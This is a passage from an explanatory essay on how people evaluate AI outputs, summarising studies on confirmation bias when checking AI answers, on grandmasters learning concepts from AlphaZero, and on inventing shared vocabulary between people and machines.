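People also bring their own biases to the checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people hard questions on medicine, law and the invented language Lojban. Each had two possible answers, and participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people questioned the AI directly. In the second, 106 paid freelancers saw its answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list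 the AI had written of things to look up.

| Who answered | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% correct | 75% correct |
| People before questioning the AI | 55% | – |
| People after questioning the AI | 71% | – |
| People with the AI's answer and online research | – | 74% |
| The same, with the AI's list of things to look up | – | 73% |
| Ten people with online research and no AI | – | 73% |

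People with the AI's help never did better than the AI alone. In the second study, online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including those who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any part of the answer made people more confident in all of it. Two of the ten people who worked without the AI scored higher than all 106 who had seen its answers, but two others did very badly, and ten people are too few to support firm conclusions.

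In the first study, participants who read the AI's arguments for both answers were more accurate when the AI was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The systems were also much weaker than today's, and the participants were not specialists. Still, these questions had known answers that research could turn up, whereas an evaluator who looked up CFCs in 1960 to check a warning about ozone would have found thirty years of reassuring toxicology.

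### Teaching people the concept

An assistant might do better to teach the evaluator the concept, so that she can judge for herself. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess, using AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by training only on games against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that led it to choose one line of play over another. They kept only the patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

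Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the new puzzles, though their gains varied widely. The sample was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. Still, the result is the most direct evidence that people can learn new ideas from a machine. The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone putting the concepts into words.

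John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should invent words for concepts that people lack. A useful word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something definite. In a small demonstration, they taught a language model new words, including one that controlled the length of its answers and one that controlled their variety. People already understood both concepts. Teaching people a word for something that only the machine distinguishes would be harder, and more relevant to unrecognised hazards.

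Chess is a favourable case for this kind of teaching. Every game has a clear result, so a player who tries a strange idea soon learns whether it works. Someone who learned a new concept of harm from an assistant might have to wait decades to learn whether the harm was real, unless the concept also predicted something measurable now, as the ozone theory did. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, while the people who approve products are rarely leading experts in every field a product touches.

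However, the concepts that past reviewers lacked were often easy to learn once someone had found them. Schoolchildren now learn how CFCs destroy ozone, and a chemist in 1930 could have understood the explanation in an afternoon. An assistant that found a hazard of that kind could probably teach it. Nobody knows whether superhuman systems would mostly find hazards of that kind, and the chess study can't answer the question because the researchers discarded every concept that a weaker program failed to learn.
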